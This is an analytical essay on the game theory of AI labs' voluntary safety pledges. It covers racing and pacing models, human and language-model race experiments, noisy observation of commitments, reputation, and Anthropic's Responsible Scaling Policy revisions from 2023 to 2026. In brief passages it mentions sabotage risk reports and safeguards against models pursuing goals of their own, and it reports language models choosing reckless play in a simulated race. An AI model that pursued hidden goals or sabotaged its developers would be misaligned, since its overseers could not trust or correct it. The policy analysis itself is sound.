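Gan does not report how much restraint lowers the lab's payoff, but the model's payoff formula gives a rough estimate. A lab that almost stops finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. Once the rivals have settled on 35%, the lab could raise its payoff by about half by going back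 to 50%. In these conditions a lab would have a strong incentive to break a published promise, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common-rule speed would not hold.

A milder pledge looks much better by the same calculation. A lab that cuts its capability research to 5% gives up only a few percent of its expected payoff and lowers everyone's risk from 75% to 65%. The lab is less likely to win the prize but more likely to survive and enjoy what it has. This result depends on the very high level of danger in the model, and a lab that thought the danger was smaller would expect to lose more of its payoff from the same restraint.

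Gan also derives when rivals respond to a *small* act of restraint by slowing down, starting from a race in which all N labs are level. They slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the other lab always slows down too. With three labs it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so a small step doesn't change the rivals' speed. The threshold rises to 8 with four labs and 15 with five.

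When one lab drops back, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But in a crowded field, each lab starts with a small chance of winning, and as that chance moves closer to even, an extra month's lead increases it by more, which is a reason to speed up. A lab can therefore hope for a better response from one close rival than from several.

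In the model, each lab picks one speed and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. It can't delay its choice until it sees whether a rival slows, or slow down first and speed up again if the rival doesn't. Gan acknowledges that letting labs respond to each other in these ways could change the speeds they choose.

### Pausing without a promise

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a proportional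 rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The firms are *racing* if both always go at top speed. They are *pacing* if they keep the most capable model at the safety threshold, which involves no risk. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as bad as the actual, changing risk does. Which behaviour can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard.

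| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

Racing adds 1 − g more units of capability than pacing in each unit of time. If both firms speed up, each extra unit is worth α − β to each firm, because the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. When the hazard is lower than this gain, a firm will race whatever its rival does, and pacing breaks down. If its rival is racing anyway, a firm that slows down gives up the full α per unit, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The hazard must therefore be higher before the firm will slow down.

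In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firm that is ahead should slow down only if it expects its rival to stop racing once they are level. The example sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and has an effective hazard of 0.9. The leading firm is level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. It earns 0.3448 (measured against its initial rate of profit) if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and both then race. If the rival instead joins it in pacing after catching up, it earns about 0.370 by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

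The firms in this model make no pledges. The leading firm slows down because the danger depends only on the most capable AI model, so by slowing it can remove the danger for both firms while the other catches up. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from a short slowdown even if its rival never slows, so a pledge to slow down would add nothing to its incentives. Between the cutoffs, a pledge could still be useful because the rival would know which of two possible equilibria to expect, as with the common format for accident reports.

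This kind of restraint is fragile, though. Between the cutoffs, a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. If safety is too far behind, the firm in front keeps racing even when its rival would be willing to pace, because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain, while firms' ability to hide their most advanced models makes it harder. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

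Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan about what the leading firm will do by itself, largely because they make a different assumption about danger. In Gan's model each lab's research adds to the danger, so a lab that stops still faces the danger from the other two, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm behind the frontier adds none. Their assumption is reasonable if the main danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had. It is less reasonable for theft or misuse, since a model slightly behind the best could still do great harm. Their result also requires a real lead, because if two firms are level and only one stops, the other still advances the frontier.

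A front-runner can also choose to pause and still have a rival exploit its restraint. Roussel and colleagues model two countries, rather than labs, that choose between racing to build superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. The outcome depends on how each country weighs catastrophe against victory and on how far ahead the front-runner is. Both pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. For some intermediate values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as they are between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. For others, the front-runner pauses without needing a promise to hold it to that, because it fears catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

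### How people and language models play the race

These models assume that players calculate their best responses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved when they were recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

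The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would choose Safe more often. A separate test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

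In analyses that the researchers had not planned, players tended to copy their opponent's last move. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This would make caution a complement, meaning that one player's restraint would tend to encourage the other's.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. In the fullest version of that analysis, for players who had themselves just played Safe in a level race, the odds were 1.8 times as high. In a further analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure for similar players was 1.3, which was not clearly distinguishable from no effect. Part of what looks like copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

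The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is even weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an otherwise similar analysis that left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to play Unsafe slightly more often.

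The experiment also differs from a race between labs in ways that matter for pledges. No player could commit in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a promise changes a rival's behaviour. A setback hurt only the winner who suffered it, so there was no shared disaster that an opponent's caution could help prevent. If players copied one another anyway, they may have been reciprocating or just trying not to lose ground.

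In a companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared 420 sequences of their play with 340 from the human participants. In the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with humans at 56%. The models differed in how they responded to their rivals and to falling behind. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both Claude Sonnet 5 and humans would do, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most.

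Telling a model that it represented a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run that test on the seven models in the main comparison, which may have understood the game better. Even so, a simulated race between language models is better evidence about the models and their prompts than about how a rival lab would respond to a pledge.

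### Commitment, self-enforcement and sacrifice

A safety pledge is a true Stackelberg commitment if rivals respond with restraint, the lab gains from that restraint, and the lab would then prefer to be less careful than it promised. Gan's results suggest that this is most likely when there are few serious competitors and the prize is large compared with what the losers keep.

A lab can also promise too much, even when it is right that its rivals will follow. In the game with complements, A does better than the original 12 with any binding pledge between 2 and 8. At 9, B still becomes more careful, but A loses more from the pledge than it gains from B's added care.

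A pledge is self-enforcing when keeping it is already the lab's best response. The danger may be so great that the leading lab would slow down whatever its rivals did, or the lab may expect them to slow down once they catch up. In the second case, getting rivals to see and believe what the lab is doing matters more than penalizing it for breaking its word. But the lab may lose its reason for restraint if it loses its lead or starts to expect a race.

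If rivals ignore the pledge or speed up, restraint usually hurts a lab, at least commercially. The lab might still choose restraint because it cares about the harm a catastrophe would do beyond its own business, and judging by Gan's figures, moderate restraint can add a good deal of safety for a small loss of expected payoff. Such a lab has a commercial reason to abandon its pledge from the first day, even before its rivals move. Binding the lab would protect its restraint from investors or future managers who care less about catastrophe, but it wouldn't make the rivals any more careful.

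Rivals' response to the same pledge can also change as the industry changes. By Gan's condition, if only two labs are at the frontier, each would always respond to a small slowdown by the other by slowing down too. If two more labs catch up, and the prize is worth less than eight times what each lab keeps anyway, the same slowdown will make the others go faster.

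## Promises that rivals cannot check, and reputation as a substitute for enforcement

A rival can respond to a lab's caution only if it can tell how careful the lab is. Anyone can read a published safety policy, but competitors cannot watch the lab's training runs, try its unreleased models or inspect the safeguards around them. In the leadership games discussed so far, the follower saw the leader's choice perfectly or worked it out in advance.

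### A choice seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens to a Stackelberg leader if the follower sees the leader's choice with slight error. This leader has more commitment power than a lab that has only published a plan, because it has already acted and cannot reverse its choice.

Suppose each lab has only two options in the game where caution is a complement. A can choose 5, its best level as leader, or 2, its level in the Nash outcome. B can choose 3.5, its best response to 5, or 2, its best response to 2. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

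| | B chooses 3.5 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 5 | 16.5, 32.25 | 3, 30 |
| A chooses 2 | 21, 9.75 | 12, 12 |

For any fixed choice by B, A earns more by choosing 2 than by choosing 5. But if B sees A's choice perfectly, A chooses 5 and earns 16.5, because if A chose 2, B would also choose 2 and A would earn only 12.

Now suppose B gets a report of A's choice that is wrong 1% of the time, and both labs are sure that A will choose 5. If the report shows 2, B will assume that it is wrong, so B chooses 3.5 whatever the report shows. But then A can choose 2 without losing B's cooperation, and earn 21, so the expectation that A will choose 5 cannot hold.

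If both expect A to choose 2, B dismisses a report of 5 in the same way and chooses 2, so A has no better choice than 2. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomises. A gained 4.5 from commitment when the report was perfect, but gains nothing when the report is right 99% of the time.

Bagwell proved that when the follower sees only a noisy report of the leader's action, the game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria as one in which both players move at once. The proof assumes that every report is possible after every action and that the follower always has a single best response.

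A small fee for looking has the same effect as a small chance of error. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) describes a model by Felix Várdy in which the follower can pay a fee to learn exactly what the leader did. A follower who is already sure what the leader did won't pay, however small the fee. The leader knows this and chooses as if its move were hidden.

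### Followers who are not sure

These arguments hold only if B is certain, before it looks, of what A did. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that the noisy game also has an equilibrium in which A randomises, and that this equilibrium's outcome is close to the leadership outcome when the noise is small.

In the example, A chooses 5 with probability 99% and 2 with probability 1%. These rare lapses give B a reason to take a report of 2 seriously, because it is equally likely to be a true report of a lapse or a false report about a careful lab. B is therefore indifferent about whether to respond to such a report with 3.5, and does so about 49% of the time. That penalty is just large enough to leave A indifferent between 5 and 2, and A earns 16.43 on average, almost as much as with a perfect report.

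This equilibrium disappears if the reports are too unreliable. In the example, only the Nash outcome is left if they are right less than 80% of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed a threshold of 75% for Bagwell's own example.

Even accurate reports don't guarantee that the players will reach the good equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens argued for that equilibrium using a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria. Oechssler and Schlag (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, instead studied players who learn or evolve over time, and found that almost all the processes they tried could settle on the outcome where the leader has no advantage. Results for games with more players are a little more encouraging. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed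 that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, small noise always leaves at least one of the original leadership outcomes approximately intact.

*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) offers a reply that doesn't need anyone to randomise. Suppose that some labs' leaders dread a catastrophe while others care mainly about revenue, and that B doesn't know which kind of leader A has. Even if B could predict exactly what each kind would do, it would still need to read the report to find out which kind it faces. In Maggi's model, if the noise is small, the outcome stays close to the leadership outcome except where different kinds of leader all make the same choice.

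Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer draw these results together by showing that when a follower is free to ignore the leader's choice, commitment is valuable only if the follower could learn something useful by looking. They think real followers nearly always could, because followers are never quite sure of the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. This seems right for AI labs, whose competitors have many reasons to be unsure about them. Bagwell's result is still a useful warning about rivals who have made up their minds. If a lab's competitors are convinced that everybody cuts corners, they will dismiss real signs of restraint as public relations, and the lab will have slowed down without influencing them.

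When a leader can vary its action by small degrees, as a lab can with many safeguards, the cost of observing that action may be a harder problem than noise. Morgan and Várdy showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard games of this kind, a small observation cost gives the players the same payoffs as if the follower could not see the leader's action. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, because the follower then has a reason to check.

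The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2007), Morgan and Várdy found that commitment lost all its value when followers could pay to see how hard the leader tried, but kept all of it when they could pay to see how effective that effort was, as long as looking cost little enough. This is probably because a follower can deduce the leader's effort from its incentives, but has to look to find out how effective the effort was. If this carries over to labs, rivals will give more attention to the results of a lab's safety tests than to its statements about how much testing it does.

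### Laboratory tests

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students in Berlin. Each leader chose between a "Stackelberg" action and a "Cournot" action, named after the economist whose duopoly model has both firms choosing at once. If the follower matched the leader's action, the leader earned 4.80 German marks from the Stackelberg action and 3.20 from the Cournot action. But for any fixed response, the Cournot action paid the leader 1.60 marks more, so the leader faced the same conflict as A.

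Each of three sessions had 40 players, half of them leaders, who played five rounds and never faced the same opponent twice. In one session, followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, leaders sealed their choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip to decide whether the message on the outside would be true. The message was wrong 1% of the time in one of these sessions and 10% in the other. Another 22 people played ten rounds with the 10% error rate.

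| Chance of a false message | Leaders choosing Stackelberg, first round | Leaders choosing Stackelberg, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Play in the noisy sessions moved away from the Cournot action, contrary to Bagwell's pure-strategy prediction. Followers mostly believed the message, giving the Cournot response in only 16 of the 212 cases where it reported the Stackelberg action. Leaders learned that followers were paying attention to the message and took advantage of this. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

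The first rounds fit Bagwell's prediction better. With 10% noise, most leaders began with the Cournot action and needed several rounds to learn that commitment was profitable, and a lab may not get many rounds. The students also knew exactly how often the messages were wrong. Leaders could not tamper with those messages, but a lab writes most of the messages about its own conduct.

In a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, leaders kept the value of commitment when the cost of observing their move was small and lost it when the cost was large, according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer. The theorists' claim that even the tiniest imperfection destroys the value of commitment therefore holds up poorly in the laboratory, but large imperfections do seem to damage it.

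### Progress that rivals see late

A secret breach of a pledge looks the same from outside as compliance. A lab that has promised to pause can keep training, and its rivals may find out only when it releases a better model. Competitors also have no direct way to check whether Anthropic observes its 14-day wait, which restricts how the company uses a new model internally.

Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model of two firms that can either race or keep pace with safety. A firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, the deployment lag, and then starts to earn profits and create danger. Each firm keeps pace with safety until it discovers that its rival has sped up, and then races forever.

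A firm that secretly races therefore builds a lead before its rival notices. That lead equals the detection lag multiplied by the difference between the firm's top speed and the speed of safety progress. Both firms have the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

How much the lag matters depends on the danger. If the effective hazard is below the lower of the model's two cutoffs, pacing fails even with a very short lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm whose rival is pacing does better to pace too, even if the rival would never retaliate. In this version of the model, two firms that are level may still race whatever the lag or the danger, since neither can make the frontier safer by slowing down alone.

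Fudenberg and Koh's formulas allow a rough calculation for the middle range. The calculation keeps the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, as in their earlier example, with a discount rate of 3, and assumes a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the best model is ahead of safety. Pacing then survives as long as a hidden lead would raise the cheat's profit by no more than about 36% over what it would earn when level with its rival. If the hazard is 0.7, the figure falls to about 10%. So when firms only moderately fear a disaster, even a small hidden advantage is enough to end their restraint.

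The model probably understates the problem in one respect, because a hidden AI system in the model does nothing until the firm deploys it, whereas a real lab can use an unreleased system to help build the next one. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators embedded in the company.

### Reputation among rivals

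In the model, firms keep holding back because each expects a race if it is caught cheating. Reputation might similarly lead a lab to keep its pledge, even if no court or contract enforces it.

Suppose A and B play the full complements game repeatedly, perhaps once for each generation of models. A promises 5 each time, and B believes it until the first breach. If A drops to 2.75 in one round, it earns 21.56 instead of 16.5, a gain of 5.06. From then on, B stops expecting special restraint from A, both labs choose 2, and A earns 12 a round, 4.5 less than it earned by keeping its promise.

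Let δ be A's discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A keeps its promise if

5.06 ≤ 4.5 × δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.53. A company that plans ahead should clear this easily. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future losses add up to 40.5, eight times the gain from cheating. B doesn't even have to hold a grudge for long, since two rounds of distrust would cost A 7.7.

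This works only if A expects to be playing in later rounds. If the race has some chance h of ending after each round, A should multiply its discount factor by 1 − h. With a discount factor of 0.9, the promise fails once h exceeds about 41%. The promise also fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. A will cheat in that round because it has no later reputation to protect. B expects this, so keeping the promise in the round before can't earn A any trust, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

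Reputation deters breaches far less when detection is slow. If B needs several rounds to discover a breach, A collects 5.06 in each of them before it loses anything.

| Rounds before B responds to a breach | Lowest discount factor at which A keeps its promise | Highest chance per round of the race ending, if the discount factor is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5% |

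If a breach stays hidden for seven rounds, a discount factor of 0.9 isn't enough even when the race never ends.

False alarms also make a reputation less valuable. Suppose B catches every breach at once, but each round there is a 5% chance that it mistakes an honest A for a cheat and never trusts it again. With the same discount factor and no chance that the race itself ends, this reduces the value of A's reputation by nearly a third. B could forgive more readily, but then A would also lose less by actually breaking its promise.

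A decisive prize weakens reputation because it may end the contest, so that the winner no longer needs its rivals' trust, and because it makes each breach more tempting. Suppose the prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps anyway (the ratio Gan assumed), and value that business at 16.5 a round with a discount factor of 0.9. A breach that raised A's chance of winning by more than about 7 percentage points would then be worthwhile, even if A suffered the full reputational loss afterwards. Near the end of a close race, a few months of extra training could plausibly raise A's chance by that much.

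Reputation should protect a pledge best when labs expect to compete for a long time and rivals discover breaches quickly. If labs believe that the first to automate AI research will win outright, they have the least reason to protect their reputations when the models are most dangerous.

### Employees, customers and regulators

Besides facing its rivals' response, a lab that breaks a promise may lose employees, customers to competitors, and the trust of regulators. If these losses lower A's payoff by at least 5.06 in the round when it cheats, A keeps its promise even if that round is the last. Smaller penalties help too. With a penalty of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, A keeps its promise until the chance of the race ending reaches about 65% a round, compared with 41% without the penalty.

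Employees are particularly important because they can see things that rivals can't. An engineer knows whether a training run has really stopped. Customers see much less, and many would benefit from getting the new model sooner. A regulator may be able to demand records, but it needs a reason to ask.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on these audiences, especially recruits. He says customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on competitors to copy a responsible practice. He accepts that commercial competition also pushes labs to lower their standards, but thinks people underestimate the pressure to raise them because it is implicit and decentralised.

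If he is right, this is a reason to think that caution is a complement, at least for practices that recruits care about. It is weaker evidence that labs will keep promises when doing so hurts them. A recruit who joins because of a pledge is another follower who has already moved, since the lab gains the employee before it has to keep the promise. The employee can resign, but may have to give up pay, shares or interesting work. The lab then worries mainly about what future recruits will think, so its decision again depends on how long the race will last and whether outsiders can find out what happened.

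Recruits also reward a practice only if they can tell that the lab follows it. A lab can easily show that it publishes safety research, but it is harder to show that it tested a model as thoroughly as it promised. And a lab that pauses for a long time, even visibly, may lose the revenue and computing power that attract researchers.

Amodei's claim that the strategy works better for the leading company raises a further difficulty. If influence over the industry depends on being ahead, a lab can tell itself that breaking a burdensome promise will preserve its ability to do good. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. These sacrifices are better evidence than recruiting stories because they show the company giving something up for its principles,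 but a lab that gave up part of its lead when it had some to spare may act differently when it has none.

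## What became of the labs' pledges, 2023 to 2026

A lab may make the same edit to its safety policy because it gave in to competition or because it learned something useful. Working out beforehand what a lab would probably do in each case helps tell the two apart.

### Three explanations for a weaker pledge

If the problem is time inconsistency, a lab will loosen its pledge after its rivals have moved, without having learned anything new about the danger. It will probably do so just as the pledge is about to become hard to keep. A lab that recalculates at every step, like the leader in Cruz's multi-period problem, will also tend to set itself lenient requirements now while promising strict ones later.

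If the lab is learning, its changes should tighten some rules and loosen others, because rules written in ignorance will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. Each change should also come with a finding that would persuade someone with no stake in the company.

The pledge may instead have been flawed from the start. It may have required something impossible, or the lab may never have meant it to be binding and readers took it more seriously than the lab did. If so, we would expect to find escape clauses in the earliest text, and later changes would come from trying to apply the rules, regardless of what rivals did.

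The same change can have more than one true explanation. A company that finds a rule burdensome will look harder for evidence that the rule is unnecessary, and may find some.

### Anthropic's policy before the rewrite

Anthropic's change log gives the best record of how one lab's pledge has changed.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready | |
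| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; wider exception for a reckless rival | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds above those that trigger ASL-3 | Clearer, slightly stricter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider left out of the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; regular public reports on risk | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
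| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated AI research | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Hard to classify |

The most recent version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and keeps the structure of the February rewrite.

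Anthropic's promise to pause lasted through the first four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original policy as a promise not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model until safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

Most of Anthropic's October 2024 changes to its safety policy look like repairs to a flawed rule. The 2023 version had required tests with a safety margin, so that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic found that nobody could predict a model's abilities that far ahead with confidence. In one area of testing it had relied on rough predictions, and it changed the policy to acknowledge this. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of how well models work on their own without first amending the policy, which on one reading was required. Neither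 change had much to do with competitors. But Anthropic also concluded from its first year that the policy needed more flexibility, which a lab looking for a way out of its promises would also have said.

The March 2025 revision, by contrast, mostly made the policy stricter. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress, and gave more detail about the safeguards each would require. The learning explanation fits these changes well enough, though a lab gives up little by writing a stricter rule for a model that doesn't exist yet.

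The change of May 14, 2025 is harder to excuse. The ASL-3 standard for protecting a model's weights had explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered, the highly sophisticated employee working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the revision minor in its change log and cited no finding that insiders had become less dangerous. Narrowing a standard a week before having to meet it is what time inconsistency predicts. But stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is one of the hardest problems in security, and Anthropic may instead have realised that it had promised too much. There is no sign that a rival's behaviour prompted the change.

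The 2023 policy had also committed Anthropic to defining the next level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. By May 2025, the company had published thresholds above ASL-3 but had left the ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined, and they stayed that way until it dropped the level. Anthropic has since said that it left the later levels vague on purpose, hoping to define them once it understood the models better. It added that it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. A promise to write a demanding rule later is particularly easy to neglect, because nobody can show that a lab has violated a rule it never wrote.

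Still, the central if-then promise worked the one time it applied. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution because it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. To meet the standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company credits the policy with prompting this work. It also says the cost was reasonable, so the episode shows that a lab will keep a pledge under that condition.

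### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. It divided its old promises into measures it would take regardless of what others did and measures it recommended for the whole industry. It kept the ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved protection against weight theft by the most capable states' spies to the second. GovAI points out that the company lowered no safeguard already in place but stopped implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

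The main argument for the change was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the argument went, the least careful labs would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic described three developments that had made the old policy hard to sustain.

The first was that its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had arrived before the trial finished. Anthropic did learn something from this, but it is an odd reason to weaken a pledge. A company that can no longer rule out a danger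 would normally become more careful, as Anthropic had with ASL-3. The ambiguity explains much better why the thresholds failed to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety towards competitiveness and growth. This was also new information, but about politics rather than the danger of the models.

The third was that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that stopping the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company, and had hoped governments would be helping by then.

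So Anthropic mainly learned that the help hadn't come. It relaxed its pledge because its rivals hadn't followed on the demanding parts, which put it closer to the position of a lab whose restraint rivals ignore. This differs somewhat from the Stackelberg story, in which the leader relaxes because its rivals have followed and can't easily turn back.

Anthropic also reversed the order that Cruz's leader would follow. It kept its current safeguards and withdrew its promises about the future, which resembles Cruz's remedy of announcing only steps the leader would still want to take when the time came. GovAI reaches much the same view by different reasoning. It considers three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and then use the exception for reckless rivals, or drop the promise and explain why. It prefers the last because it considers honesty about constraints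 better than a commitment the company won't follow.

How much influence Anthropic lost by doing this depends on whether anyone had believed the old promise. GovAI had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If rivals thought so too, the promise had little effect on their plans.

### A threshold that moved as a model approached it

One part of the rewritten policy fits time inconsistency better than the rest. Under the old policy, a model would cross the lower of the two AI research thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main ways a model might pursue goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

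On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only the higher of the two thresholds, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic stopped promising to write an affirmative case and instead recommended that the whole industry make a similar argument.

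Anthropic continued some of the work. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day it announced its decision about the threshold. But a lab invites suspicion when it drops a threshold just as its models approach it, even if it has good reasons.

According to GovAI, Anthropic also justified the rewrite by arguing that the old rules discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The argument is sound, and it applies to any if-then pledge in which the lab itself judges whether the condition has been met. In an uncertain case, the lab can avoid what it promised to do, without breaking or amending the pledge, by concluding that the model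 is just below the threshold.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified a similar uncertainty. Some readers thought that doubling the rate of progress might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the rate of progress. The threshold would therefore have been easier to reach under the reading Anthropic ruled out. The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

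### What Anthropic offered instead, and who felt let down

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that posed significant additional risks. Each report would explain why Anthropic had decided to go ahead. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it called ambitious but not binding. By April, it had met two of these goals by launching several long-shot research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

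Researchers at GovAI were unhappy with version 3.0 when they first read it but came to like it better, largely because no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also thought that if Anthropic admitted in a report that a risk was too high but defended the release anyway, this would attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. And they argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

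The angriest reactions came from people in the AI safety community who had taken the pause as a promise. One critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited him to hold it accountable. Others said people had made career decisions based on the policy. Defenders of the rewrite replied that a completely new kind of policy was always going to change drastically. They also asked for specifics about who had promised what to whom, and saw few.

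The policy's text partly supports the defenders. Anthropic had called it an evolving document from the beginning, and every version had some exception for the behaviour of other developers. But GovAI found that Anthropic had given the impression that the pause was binding and had failed to correct that impression. Anyone who took a job there because of it had already done so by February 2026. In this respect the episode looks like a leader revising its plan after a follower has responded, although the follower was an employee and not a rival lab.

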